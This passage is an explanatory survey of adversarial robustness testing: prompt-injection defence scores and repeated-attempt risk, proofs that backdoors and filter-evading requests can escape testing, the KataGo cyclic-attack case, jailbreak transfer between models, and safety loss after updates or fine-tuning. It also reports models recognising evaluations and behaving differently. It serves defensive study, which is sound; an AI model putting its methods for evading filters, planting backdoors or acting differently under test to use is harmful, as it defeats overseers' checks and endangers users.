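High percentages can hide a lot of risk when attackers can try again. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported in October that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, had stopped 97.13 percent of indirect injections. Cross took the figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, where the result appears as a chart. If each attempt independently had a 2.87 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would be

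1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ = 0.946,

or about 95 percent. For Astra, whose score on the same kind of test was 99.79 percent, it would be 19 percent after 100 attempts and 88 percent after 1,000.

These are illustrations, because the score isn't the chance that a given attempt will succeed. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defined the failure rate as the number of successful attackers divided by the number of queries to the model. Suppose 100 attackers each succeed after 35 queries. The failure rate is then 100/3,500, so the model scores 97.1 percent even though every attacker succeeded.

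Attempts on the same target aren't independent either. The next table compares measured success rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier's post, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
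|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, 47 percent of attempts might succeed in one scenario out of ten, and none in the other nine. The average for a single attempt would be 4.7 percent, but even 100 attempts at each scenario would succeed in only 10 percent of the scenarios. An operator whose use resembles the easy scenario could still face a success rate close to 47 percent per attempt.

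An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than we would predict by treating each attempt as independent. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their program's early attempts all failed. It then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. If testing had stopped after the early attempts, the defence would have looked strong.

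Different benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 has three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, which makes Luna the safest. In the results that Schneier quotes, Luna was the least safe. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9 percent of the time against Luna, 30.4 percent against Terra and 20.0 percent against Sol. OpenAI later reported a figure of 27.0 percent for Sol in a Gray Swan test.

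The operator should therefore measure how often attackers succeed within the number of attempts a real attacker could make before the site notices. Limiting uploads from new accounts would reduce both that number and the risk without changing the filter.

### What testing cannot settle

Nasr and colleagues write that, at best, a test fails to prove that a defence is broken. Another team with more time or a new idea may still break it, as happened after each repair of a Go program. Language models are also harder to test because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. When OpenAI replayed ordinary programming work with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 8.83 percent of cases, compared with 0.75 percent in the original traffic.

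Testing also has mathematical limits under particular assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find. A backdoor is a hidden way to make the model give a wrong answer on demand. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a check that makes the model give the wrong label if the faintest details of a picture contain a valid signature for the rest of it. The supplier can make almost any picture pass this check with invisible changes. A tester without the key cannot feasibly forge a signature, so the altered model behaves exactly like the unaltered one in every test the tester can run.

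This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It tampers with the random numbers used in training, but it covers only some simple training methods and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. An operator who distrusts a supplier therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing, though neither result implies that honestly trained models contain one. Randomised smoothing would still help if the operator added the noise, because its certificate holds for any network, with or without a backdoor.

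Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025 that some language models can't be protected by a prompt filter that has less computing time than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computing time to solve and can't be solved faster by using more machines. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that the model will solve the puzzle and act on the request. It doesn't show how many deployed models would do this, and it covers only filters outside the model. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system uses numbers from inside the model, which might reveal the request once the model has solved the puzzle.

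Schneier goes further and writes that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case. A commenter objected that the paper linked in support dealt with jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might be able to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems right, because the filtering theorem concerns harmful requests hidden from a weaker filter. It does not rule out a model or a surrounding system that never treats web page text as an instruction.

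## A repair followed through several rounds in the game of Go

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Since 2022, outside researchers have attacked it repeatedly, and its developer, David Wu, has repaired it after each round. The researchers also tried their own repairs and published detailed results, so readers can follow these fixes well past the point where most tests stop.

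In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who will win. A search program then plays out possible continuations and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. The number of search steps per move, called visits, controls how far KataGo looks ahead. Recent versions exceed human level with only 64 visits. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

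### The attacks on the original program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It trained against copies of KataGo whose weights did not change, moving to stronger versions as it improved, and used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

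The attacker's first method worked when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games this way. The researchers then hard-coded a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result. Like a fix to ordinary software, the rule prevents every early pass. With the rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

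Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a weakness that no such rule covers. In this cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human would capture the small group inside the ring in time. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

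The attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only a little. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

### Why a repair should have worked

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair and gave several reasons to expect success. KataGo is far better than humans at its task, whereas image and language models often are not. An attacker can only make legal moves, so the range of possible inputs is narrow. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the aim is already to play well against a hostile opponent, and robustness need not reduce ordinary skill. The defenders also had a clear target, since people can teach a novice to avoid the cyclic attack.

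### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more of these positions. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. With search set to 32 visits, it won all 50 test games.

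Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, but had moved the ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

Tseng and colleagues next tested the network of December 2023. They report that fine-tuning the attacker raised its win rate from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the compute used for the defence. Their introduction doesn't give the search setting for the 92 percent, although the win rate depends heavily on it. In the detailed results, the cyclic attacker won 65 percent of games against this network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The compute counted for the defence also includes all of KataGo's training, most of which went into learning Go. The attack therefore took little compute compared with building a Go program, but not necessarily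 compared with repairing one.

They also trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. It found a different method, the gift attack, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture, so a group of the attacker's stones survives when it should have died. The repair probably didn't create this weakness, because Wu found that older networks also misjudge such positions.

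In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to 0 at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that builds a larger ring. It won 56 percent of games against the May network even at 65,536 visits. They made it by fine-tuning an older attacker for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with the estimated 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May network.

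### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Wu's repairs used a fairly small set of positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried adversarial training with full games, starting from the unrepaired 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the repaired version.

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games with enough search. But the next attacker won 59 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, and 42 percent at 65,536. The attacks all involved a ring of stones around a smaller group. The ring's size, position and inner shape varied from round to round, but a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

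The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, even though robustness and skill need not conflict in this game. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired version won 66 percent of games against the repaired one, although both were still far better than humans.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so each layer worked mostly with neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within one layer.

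The researchers trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, with no further training, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version of the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The weakness also appeared on a small 11 by 11 board. In one position with a ring, the transformer gave the losing side a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for that side fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

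Alternating convolutional and transformer parts within a network may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this design significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44 percent. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable.

### What the repairs achieved

The table shows the results that Tseng and colleagues reported for new attacks after each repair. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, and a dash marks a setting without a stated result.

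| Network attacked | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the network's | Attacker's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
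| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, next attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained from an early attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained from the original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

Training KataGo on attacks protected it well against those attacks and made new ones harder to find. Wang and colleagues needed more compute per point of win rate against the repaired network than against the original. Two of the three attackers trained against the nine-round version almost never won once KataGo used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack still worked at 10 million.

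These figures don't show which repaired network is the most robust. The May 2024 network lost to its attacker more often than the May 2023 network did, although the later network had received almost five times as much training on attack positions. But the researchers had trained the attackers for different lengths of time. The transformer's figure is also hard to compare with the others, because its attacker used more than four times as much compute as the network itself.

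### Why the weakness keeps returning

Other Go programs share the weakness. The original attacker, without training against either program, won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from game records and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used it against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The website's page *Vision transformer* also lists Golaxy.

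With convolutional networks largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays against itself may never explore some kinds of position, so its mistakes there go uncorrected. This would explain why so many programs fail in the same way. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not compare KataGo with an equally strong program trained by another method. They also leave open the possibility that deep learning in general is the cause.

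Adding rings to the training data failed to solve the problem, which self-play alone doesn't explain. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu points to poor generalisation. Players use a rule of thumb to judge whether an enclosed empty point helps keep a group alive, but it can fail when the group forms a ring. Wu thinks the network relies on similar patterns. People can usually learn the exception from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many variants. The number of variants grows quickly because the groups can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they threaten each other.

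The nine rounds fit this account. Each attacker used mainly one style of ring, and what KataGo learned from it did not prepare it for the next. Greater variety might therefore help, but producing it took a lot of compute. Across all nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less compute, or training against a population of different opponents, but they did not test either idea.

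### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still being trained, and its training page lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, trained by outside contributors. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released a transformer network that gives significantly stronger analysis. Neither page mentions cyclic attacks. The vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness. But the network tested there was much weaker and had far less training, so only a new attack could settle the question.

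Wu says in the interview that training on hand-made examples has corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the network can always encounter some unusual arrangement of stones that it gets wrong. Someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games will rarely meet such a position, but an opponent can try to create one.

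### What a tester can learn from the case

After a repair, testers should try variants that a person would recognise as the same trick. For the photo site, they would change the size, shape and position of the noise pattern that the new filter has learned to resist. They should also sometimes restart a search from scratch or from an early, undeveloped attack, because most of the attackers that started from a finished cyclic attack refined it, while the gift attack came from an attacker that did not yet have a fixed method.

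A failed attack can be misleading even when the same team has succeeded before. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made those versions of KataGo look robust, but the final attacker beat every version. The attacker with the larger ring won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although the one trained specifically against that network had won only 27 percent. Testers should keep old versions and run new attacks on them to find out how much the earlier tests missed.

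The amount of computation also affects which attack is the most dangerous. The attacker that won 91 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 5 percent at 4,096 visits. The next attacker in the series won 59 percent at that higher setting. A language model with adjustable reasoning time needs to be tested at the settings its users will have.

Go differs from language and vision in ways that affect how far these results apply. The result of a game automatically shows whether an attack worked, whereas the photo site needs moderators to judge whether a picture is still recognisably violent. The attackers in Go also needed hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, whereas the injections against Gemini cost very little to find. These differences support Tseng and colleagues' view that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

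KataGo's training, however, was unusually narrow. Language models learn from far more varied material, and a developer can explain a trick to them in words, which nobody can do with KataGo. Language models may therefore generalise better from one attack to the next than KataGo did from one ring to another.

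## Checking whether a fix carries over to another model or version

Suppose the photo site's repaired filter has passed its tests, and a few months later the supplier releases a new version. The operator needs to know whether the repair carries over, that is, whether it also protects the new version. Attackers hope for attack transfer, where an attack built on one model also works on another.

Attacks carry over to another model more easily than fixes do. Suppose the old and new filters each have ten weaknesses and share three. An attacker who tries all ten known attacks on the new filter succeeds with three, and needs only one. A fix that removes the old filter's ten weaknesses removes at most three from the new filter and leaves at least seven. Real weaknesses can't be counted so neatly, but the results follow the same pattern. The cyclic attack won games against several Go programs it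 had not trained against. The prompt defence Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini but hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why attacks transfer

Consider two linear picture filters like the one described earlier, each with 10,000 weights of +0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who has only the first filter's weights chooses a pattern that changes each pixel by 0.01 and lowers that filter's total by 2. On the second filter, each pixel lowers the total by 0.0002 if the two filters' weights have the same sign there, and raises it by 0.0002 if they don't. If the signs agree at a share *q* of the pixels, the second total falls by

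2 · (2*q* − 1).

If the weights are unrelated, *q* is about one half and the pattern barely changes the total. At 75 percent agreement the total falls by 1, which brings a picture with a total of 1 to the borderline. At 60 percent it falls by only 0.4, but the attacker can still get a fall of 1 by changing each pixel by 0.025. The attacker doesn't need to know the second filter's weights in any of these cases.

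*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Szegedy and others with discovering transfer in 2014, and reports an early explanation from Goodfellow and others, who suggested a year later that successful perturbations line up with a model's weights. The same perturbation can line up with the weights of separately trained models because those models learn from similar data. Battista Biggio, a security researcher at the University of Cagliari, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that different classifiers often learn the same correlations, which makes a training set as widely used as ImageNet a shared risk. If two models rely on the same faint texture, their decision boundaries lie in similar places, and a perturbation that erases the texture can push a picture across both.

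### Transfer between image classifiers

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They built most of the attacks on ResNet-50, allowed changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, and tested the resulting pictures on other networks. The table shows the share of 1,000 pictures that each network misclassified under a basic step-by-step attack and under GRA, one of the strongest attacks of the same general type.

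| Network tested | Basic attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, on which the attacks were built | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| Network protected by HGD, which removes noise from pictures | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 49.7% |

The basic attack works better than the other attack on ResNet-50 but much worse on every other network, because it fits its pattern too closely to a single network. Many of the stronger methods combine slopes from several steps or from nearby points, so the pattern depends less on one network's quirks. Someone who tested HGD only with the basic attack would conclude that HGD stops nearly all transferred attacks. The adversarially trained network's figures include pictures it would have got wrong without any attack. These pictures probably account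 for most of the 39.7 percent, since a cruder one-step attack gave almost the same figure.

Transfer is much rarer when the attacker needs a particular wrong label. One such attack succeeded on every picture with ResNet-50, but on only 6.2 percent with VGG-16 and 0.9 percent with ViT. This doesn't help the photo site, because its filter has only two labels, so any mistake on a violent picture gives the attacker the label they want.

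Attacks can transfer to a model even when its weights are secret, because an attacker can train a substitute. The attacker sends pictures to the protected model, records the labels it returns, trains the substitute to reproduce them, and attacks the substitute with full access to its weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences with attacks built on substitute models, and seven improved security by less than 25 percent over an undefended network.

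A repaired model can even help attackers target other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained image models transfer better than those built on ordinary ones, including to networks of a different design. One possible reason is that adversarially trained models rely less on fragile features specific to them, so an attack on them has to use features that other models share. A supplier that publishes a robust model's weights may therefore make other companies' models easier to attack.

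*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a single adversarial example will transfer to another model. This matters to an attacker who has one chance, but much less to one who can upload a hundred pictures.

### Transfer between language models

In 2023, researchers developed jailbreaks using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the jailbreaks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 1, whose weights were secret.

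Transfer is much less regular than those figures suggest. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised texts against pairs of models that accept both pictures and words, then tried each text on 14 other models. The success rate of a single text ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and it appeared to be higher on models built from the same language model as the pair attacked.

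*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examined what determines whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. The study tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. It measured the similarity of two models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and comparing which prompts each model represented internally as close to one another. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Very similar models never showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar ones showed strong transfer.

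They then changed the similarity on purpose. In one of three experiments, they trained Qwen-2.5 14B on answers that Gemma-2 27B had given to harmless instructions. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the retrained Qwen became more successful on Gemma. Collecting the training answers required sending Gemma only harmless instructions, so a supplier that watches for suspicious prompts would have had nothing to notice.

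The experiment closest to the operator's situation is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026). It began with 75 small language models of a billion weights each, three for each of 25 collections of training text. Models trained on the same collection differed only in the random seed used in their initial training (pretraining). The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

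| What two models have in common | Correlation of their failure rates, prompt by prompt | Prompts that nearly always break one and also nearly always break the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, safety training in a different order | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same training text, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different training text | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" means in at least nine answers out of ten. Repeating the pretraining on the same text changed which jailbreaks worked, almost as much as pretraining on different text did. Even with the same seed, the correlation was only 0.844, because graphics processors introduce tiny differences in the arithmetic that grow during training.

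This affects testers more than attackers. The tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from another run. But when Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by success, the best template for a model remained the best after a new pretraining run in only 27 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent after new safety training. They conclude that a new run may need its own attack tests. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the program that judged the answers missed many refusals, but human labels on a sample showed the same gap.

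### Newer versions and old attacks

Newer models are often safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that success rates fell overall with each release. But *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that some newer models, such as Qwen3, can do worse than their predecessors.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of one model family. A search program evolved varied attacks against each generation, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. The attacks succeeded 21.3 percent of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0 percent against Gemma 2, 33.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent against Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the rise at Gemma 3 isn't statistically significant, although it appeared in every run. The models also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first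 to accept images.

Mitra also replayed each collection of attacks on the other generations. On Gemma 3, attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only by replaying old attacks would have measured a success rate five to seven times lower than a fresh search found. Those rates are still high enough to make the old attacks useful to an attacker.

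Averages also hide changes in which kinds of request succeed. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83.3 to 1.9 percent, but for misinformation it fell only from 79.6 to 52.8 percent. The update would therefore have helped the operator of a news site much less than the operator of a programming forum.

### When transfer fails, and what that means for fixes

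In 2024, two groups tried and failed to transfer jailbreaks hidden in pictures between models that accept pictures and text. Gupta and colleagues explain this by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal numbers.

Suppose a model turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers φ(*x*) and outputs the weighted sum *w* · φ(*x*). A second model with both the internal numbers and the weights rotated in the same way gives the same output for every input, so any change to *x* affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the internal numbers, the first output changes by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · (*Q*δ), where *Q* is the rotation. For the attack that is strongest on the first model and a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the second model is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on the first, or 2.5 percent when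 *H* is 1,000, and the output is equally likely to move in the intended direction or the opposite one.

Experiments agree with the calculation. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well between them, but perturbations of inner layers mostly did not. On this account, the picture jailbreaks failed to transfer because the tested models convert a picture into internal numbers for a language model, so changing the picture is like changing those numbers. Picture attacks did transfer between models whose internal numbers were closely aligned.

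Some fixes, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer filter, depend on a model's internal numbers. If another model arranged those numbers differently, the old probe's scores would be close to meaningless, even if the two models gave identical answers. The developers would have to train a new probe.

Related models may be similar enough for such a fix to carry over in part. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes taking an internal direction associated with safety from one model and building it into another. This consistently made the second model safer, but by varying amounts.

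### Inputs that an update makes worse

Even when the supplier includes the repair in an update and the average result improves, the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips. With *y* for the correct label and *N* for the number of test inputs, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[old(*x*) = *y* and new(*x*) ≠ *y*],

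where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is the reverse, a mistake that the update corrects. New accuracy equals old accuracy plus the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a supplier who reports only the two accuracies leaves both flip rates unknown.

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, twice with different starting weights. Each copy classified 78.3 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 percent. If those differences were split evenly between new mistakes and corrected ones, replacing one copy with the other would cause new mistakes on 5.2 percent of pictures without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused new mistakes on 3 percent of pictures.

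Their remedy, focal distillation, penalizes the new model during training when its scores move away from the old model's, with extra weight on pictures the old model got right. In a test with two networks of the same design, it cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent and barely changed overall accuracy.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. They call an input a robustness negative flip if no attack within the limit fooled the old model on it but some attack fools the new one:

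RNF = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[old(*x*′) = *y* and new(*x*″) ≠ *y*].

Here *x*′ is the attacked version of the input found by searching against the old model, and *x*″ is the one found by searching against the new model. The second search is essential because replaying *x*′ on the new model would miss every input that needs a different perturbation to fool the new model.

Suppose the photo site tests both versions of its filter on 10,000 pictures. Before the update, 6,000 withstand attack, and after it 6,500 do.

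| | Withstands attack after the update | Fooled after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstood attack before | 5,600 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Fooled before | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

Robust accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent because the update made 900 vulnerable pictures safe and 400 safe pictures vulnerable. The robustness negative flip rate is therefore 4 percent of all pictures, but 6.7 percent of those that were safe before. If an attacker has 20 pictures drawn at random from that previously safe group, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one works against the new filter. Robust accuracy would have risen by the same amount if the update had made 500 pictures safe and none vulnerable, or 4,000 safe and 3,500 vulnerable. The operator can distinguish these cases only by comparing the old and new results picture by picture.

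### How many robust models lose

Angioni and colleagues took seven defended CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, ranked them from M1 (least robust) to M7 (most robust), and treated every replacement of one model by another as an update. They searched for attacks against each model on 2,000 test images, within the leaderboard's usual limit on perturbations. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the images became newly vulnerable.

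They also tried to prevent this with robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), which continues adversarial training of the new model with two added penalties. One keeps the model's outputs close to their starting values on all attacked images. The other pulls them towards the old model's outputs on the attacked images that the old model classified correctly. They tried RCAT on ten updates, and the table shows the results for four of them, converted into numbers of images.

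| Update | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Newly protected | Newly vulnerable | Newly vulnerable with RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 58.45% | 59.35% | 144 | 126 | 120 |
| M2 to M5 | 55.95% | 59.35% | 173 | 105 | 97 |
| M6 to M7 | 60.55% | 63.30% | 135 | 80 | 100 |
| M1 to M7 | 55.85% | 63.30% | 214 | 65 | 56 |

The first update lost 126 images but still had a net gain of 18. RCAT reduced the losses in seven of the ten updates and increased them in three. On average it lowered the loss rate by 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four images in 2,000. It reduced ordinary negative flips more, by a full point, and raised ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points while keeping robust accuracy nearly unchanged. Angioni and colleagues reasonably judge it the best of the methods they compared, but an operator can't rely on it to prevent regressions under attack.

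Some of the counted losses may not be real. If the search against the old model missed a perturbation that would have worked, the image seems to become vulnerable with the update, although it was already vulnerable before.

### How later changes can weaken a safeguard

An operator may also damage a repair by training the repaired model further for another purpose. In the same experiments, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the new robust models with focal distillation, which uses no attacked images. In the update from M2 to M5, only 12 passes over 40,000 images cut M5's error rate on unattacked images from 12.89 to 5.35 percent but raised its error rate under attack from 40.65 to 84.05 percent.

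Over the ten updates, the error rate under attack rose by 15.1 points on average, with individual increases ranging from 4.2 to 43.4 points. It rose much less for M7 than for M5. The operator therefore can't predict from the training recipe alone how much of a repair will survive. Ordinary accuracy improved with every update, so the operator couldn't have detected the loss from the ordinary test.

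Safety training in language models can weaken in a similar way. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made models less safe, and the choice of examples affected the result. More training on harmless data may not undo the damage. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had become misaligned after training on a narrow dataset gave an answer with a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, its answer to the same prompt still scored 55. This is only one prompt, but an operator who plans to restore safety through more training should test whether it worked.

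Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, carries a similar risk. Answers to harmless questions contain few refusals, so training on them does little to teach a model to refuse. Angell and colleagues expected this, so they mixed 5,120 refusals of harmful requests into the training data to preserve the safeguards of the model they were training.

Compression also changes the weights, because developers round them to fewer digits (quantisation) or delete some of them (pruning) to make a model smaller and faster. Suppose an engineer rounds the 10,000 weights of a linear picture filter to the nearest 0.001. With pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounding errors typically shift the total by about 0.017. An untouched violent picture with a total of 1 stays blocked. But if the repair only keeps an attacked picture's total just above zero, say at 0.01,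 the rounding may let that picture through. Attacked inputs are more likely than ordinary ones to lie close to the boundary, because the attacker has pushed them towards it. A compressed model can keep its ordinary accuracy and still lose part of a repair, so the operator should test the compressed version that the site will run.

### What the operator can reuse

The attack collection is worth keeping, but only as a first screen. Attacks found on a well-defended model may be especially useful. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack texts built on Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, transferred better to the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than attacks built on Qwen 2.5 did to Llama 3.2. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of models.

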